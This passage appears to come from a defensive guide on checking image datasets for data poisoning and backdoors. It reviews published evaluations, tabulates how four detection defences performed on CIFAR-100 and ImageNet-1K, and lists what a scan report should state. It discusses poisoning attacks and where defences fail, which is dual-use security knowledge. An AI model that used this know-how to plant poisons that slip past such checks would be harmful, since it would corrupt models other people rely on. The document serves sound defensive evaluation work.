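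Averages can also hide the worst cases. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that tests of triggerless attacks usually average results over randomly chosen targets, although some targets are much easier to attack than others. They propose ways to tell easy targets from hard ones using only a clean model. A planted test should include both easy targets and images on which a mistake would be especially harmful.

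### What a review of 183 papers found

Published results are a poor substitute for testing on one's own data. In the November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, most of the 183 papers relied on small, simple image sets, and only about 5% reported running time. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, but by their own count about 58% of the papers considered one and about 42% did not.

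The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments, using over 170 days of computing time. They tested defences with default settings on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four kinds of network. Four of the defences detect or select individual images: spectral signatures, Meta-Sift, SCALE-UP and BadExpert, which checks images sent to a deployed model. Each cell gives the attack success rate after the defence and the accuracy on ordinary images, both in percent, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

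| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 63.5 / 57.9 | 84.6 / 16.0 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 / 63.2 | 84.7 / 19.6 |
| BadExpert | 73.9 / 82.1 | 57.3 / 76.8 |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7 / 12.3 | 0.2 / 70.8 |

Without attacks or defences, the models averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, spectral signatures and SCALE-UP left most attacks working and also made the models far less accurate. With SCALE-UP, accuracy there was only 20.2% even when nothing was poisoned, so a test on clean data is essential.

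The failure is partly due to how the attacks were set up. Poisons with changed labels outnumbered the clean images of the target class, as they did in the Tiny ImageNet tests of SCR. There were over 10,000 poisons and roughly 1,300 clean images. Abad and colleagues also acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

Meta-Sift's result on ImageNet-1K looks excellent but is hard to reconcile with its 12.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The small subset it selects can't train a good model from scratch. The ImageNet models may have started from weights already trained on ImageNet, in which case they would have stayed accurate whatever the subset contained. A developer who trains from scratch probably won't get the same result.

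When the reviewers repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, while accuracy stayed stable for most. One successful retraining run is therefore weak evidence that a scan worked. A defence can also be too slow to use, and three of those tested did not finish some runs within ten hours.

### What a report on a scanned dataset should state

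- The dataset's version, sources and class sizes, and the number of images scanned.
- The detector, its settings, the trial model, and how the developer set the threshold.
- The number and origin of the clean references, and who checked them.
- The false positive rate on separate clean images, with its 95% interval.
- The number of images flagged and removed, by class and by source.
- The size of any human-reviewed sample, how the developer chose it, and how many flags the reviewers confirmed.
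- The kinds and numbers of planted poisons, how many the scan found, and how well each attack worked after removal.
- Overall and per-class accuracy over several training runs, compared with random removal.
- The running time and hardware, and the kinds of attack that nobody tested.
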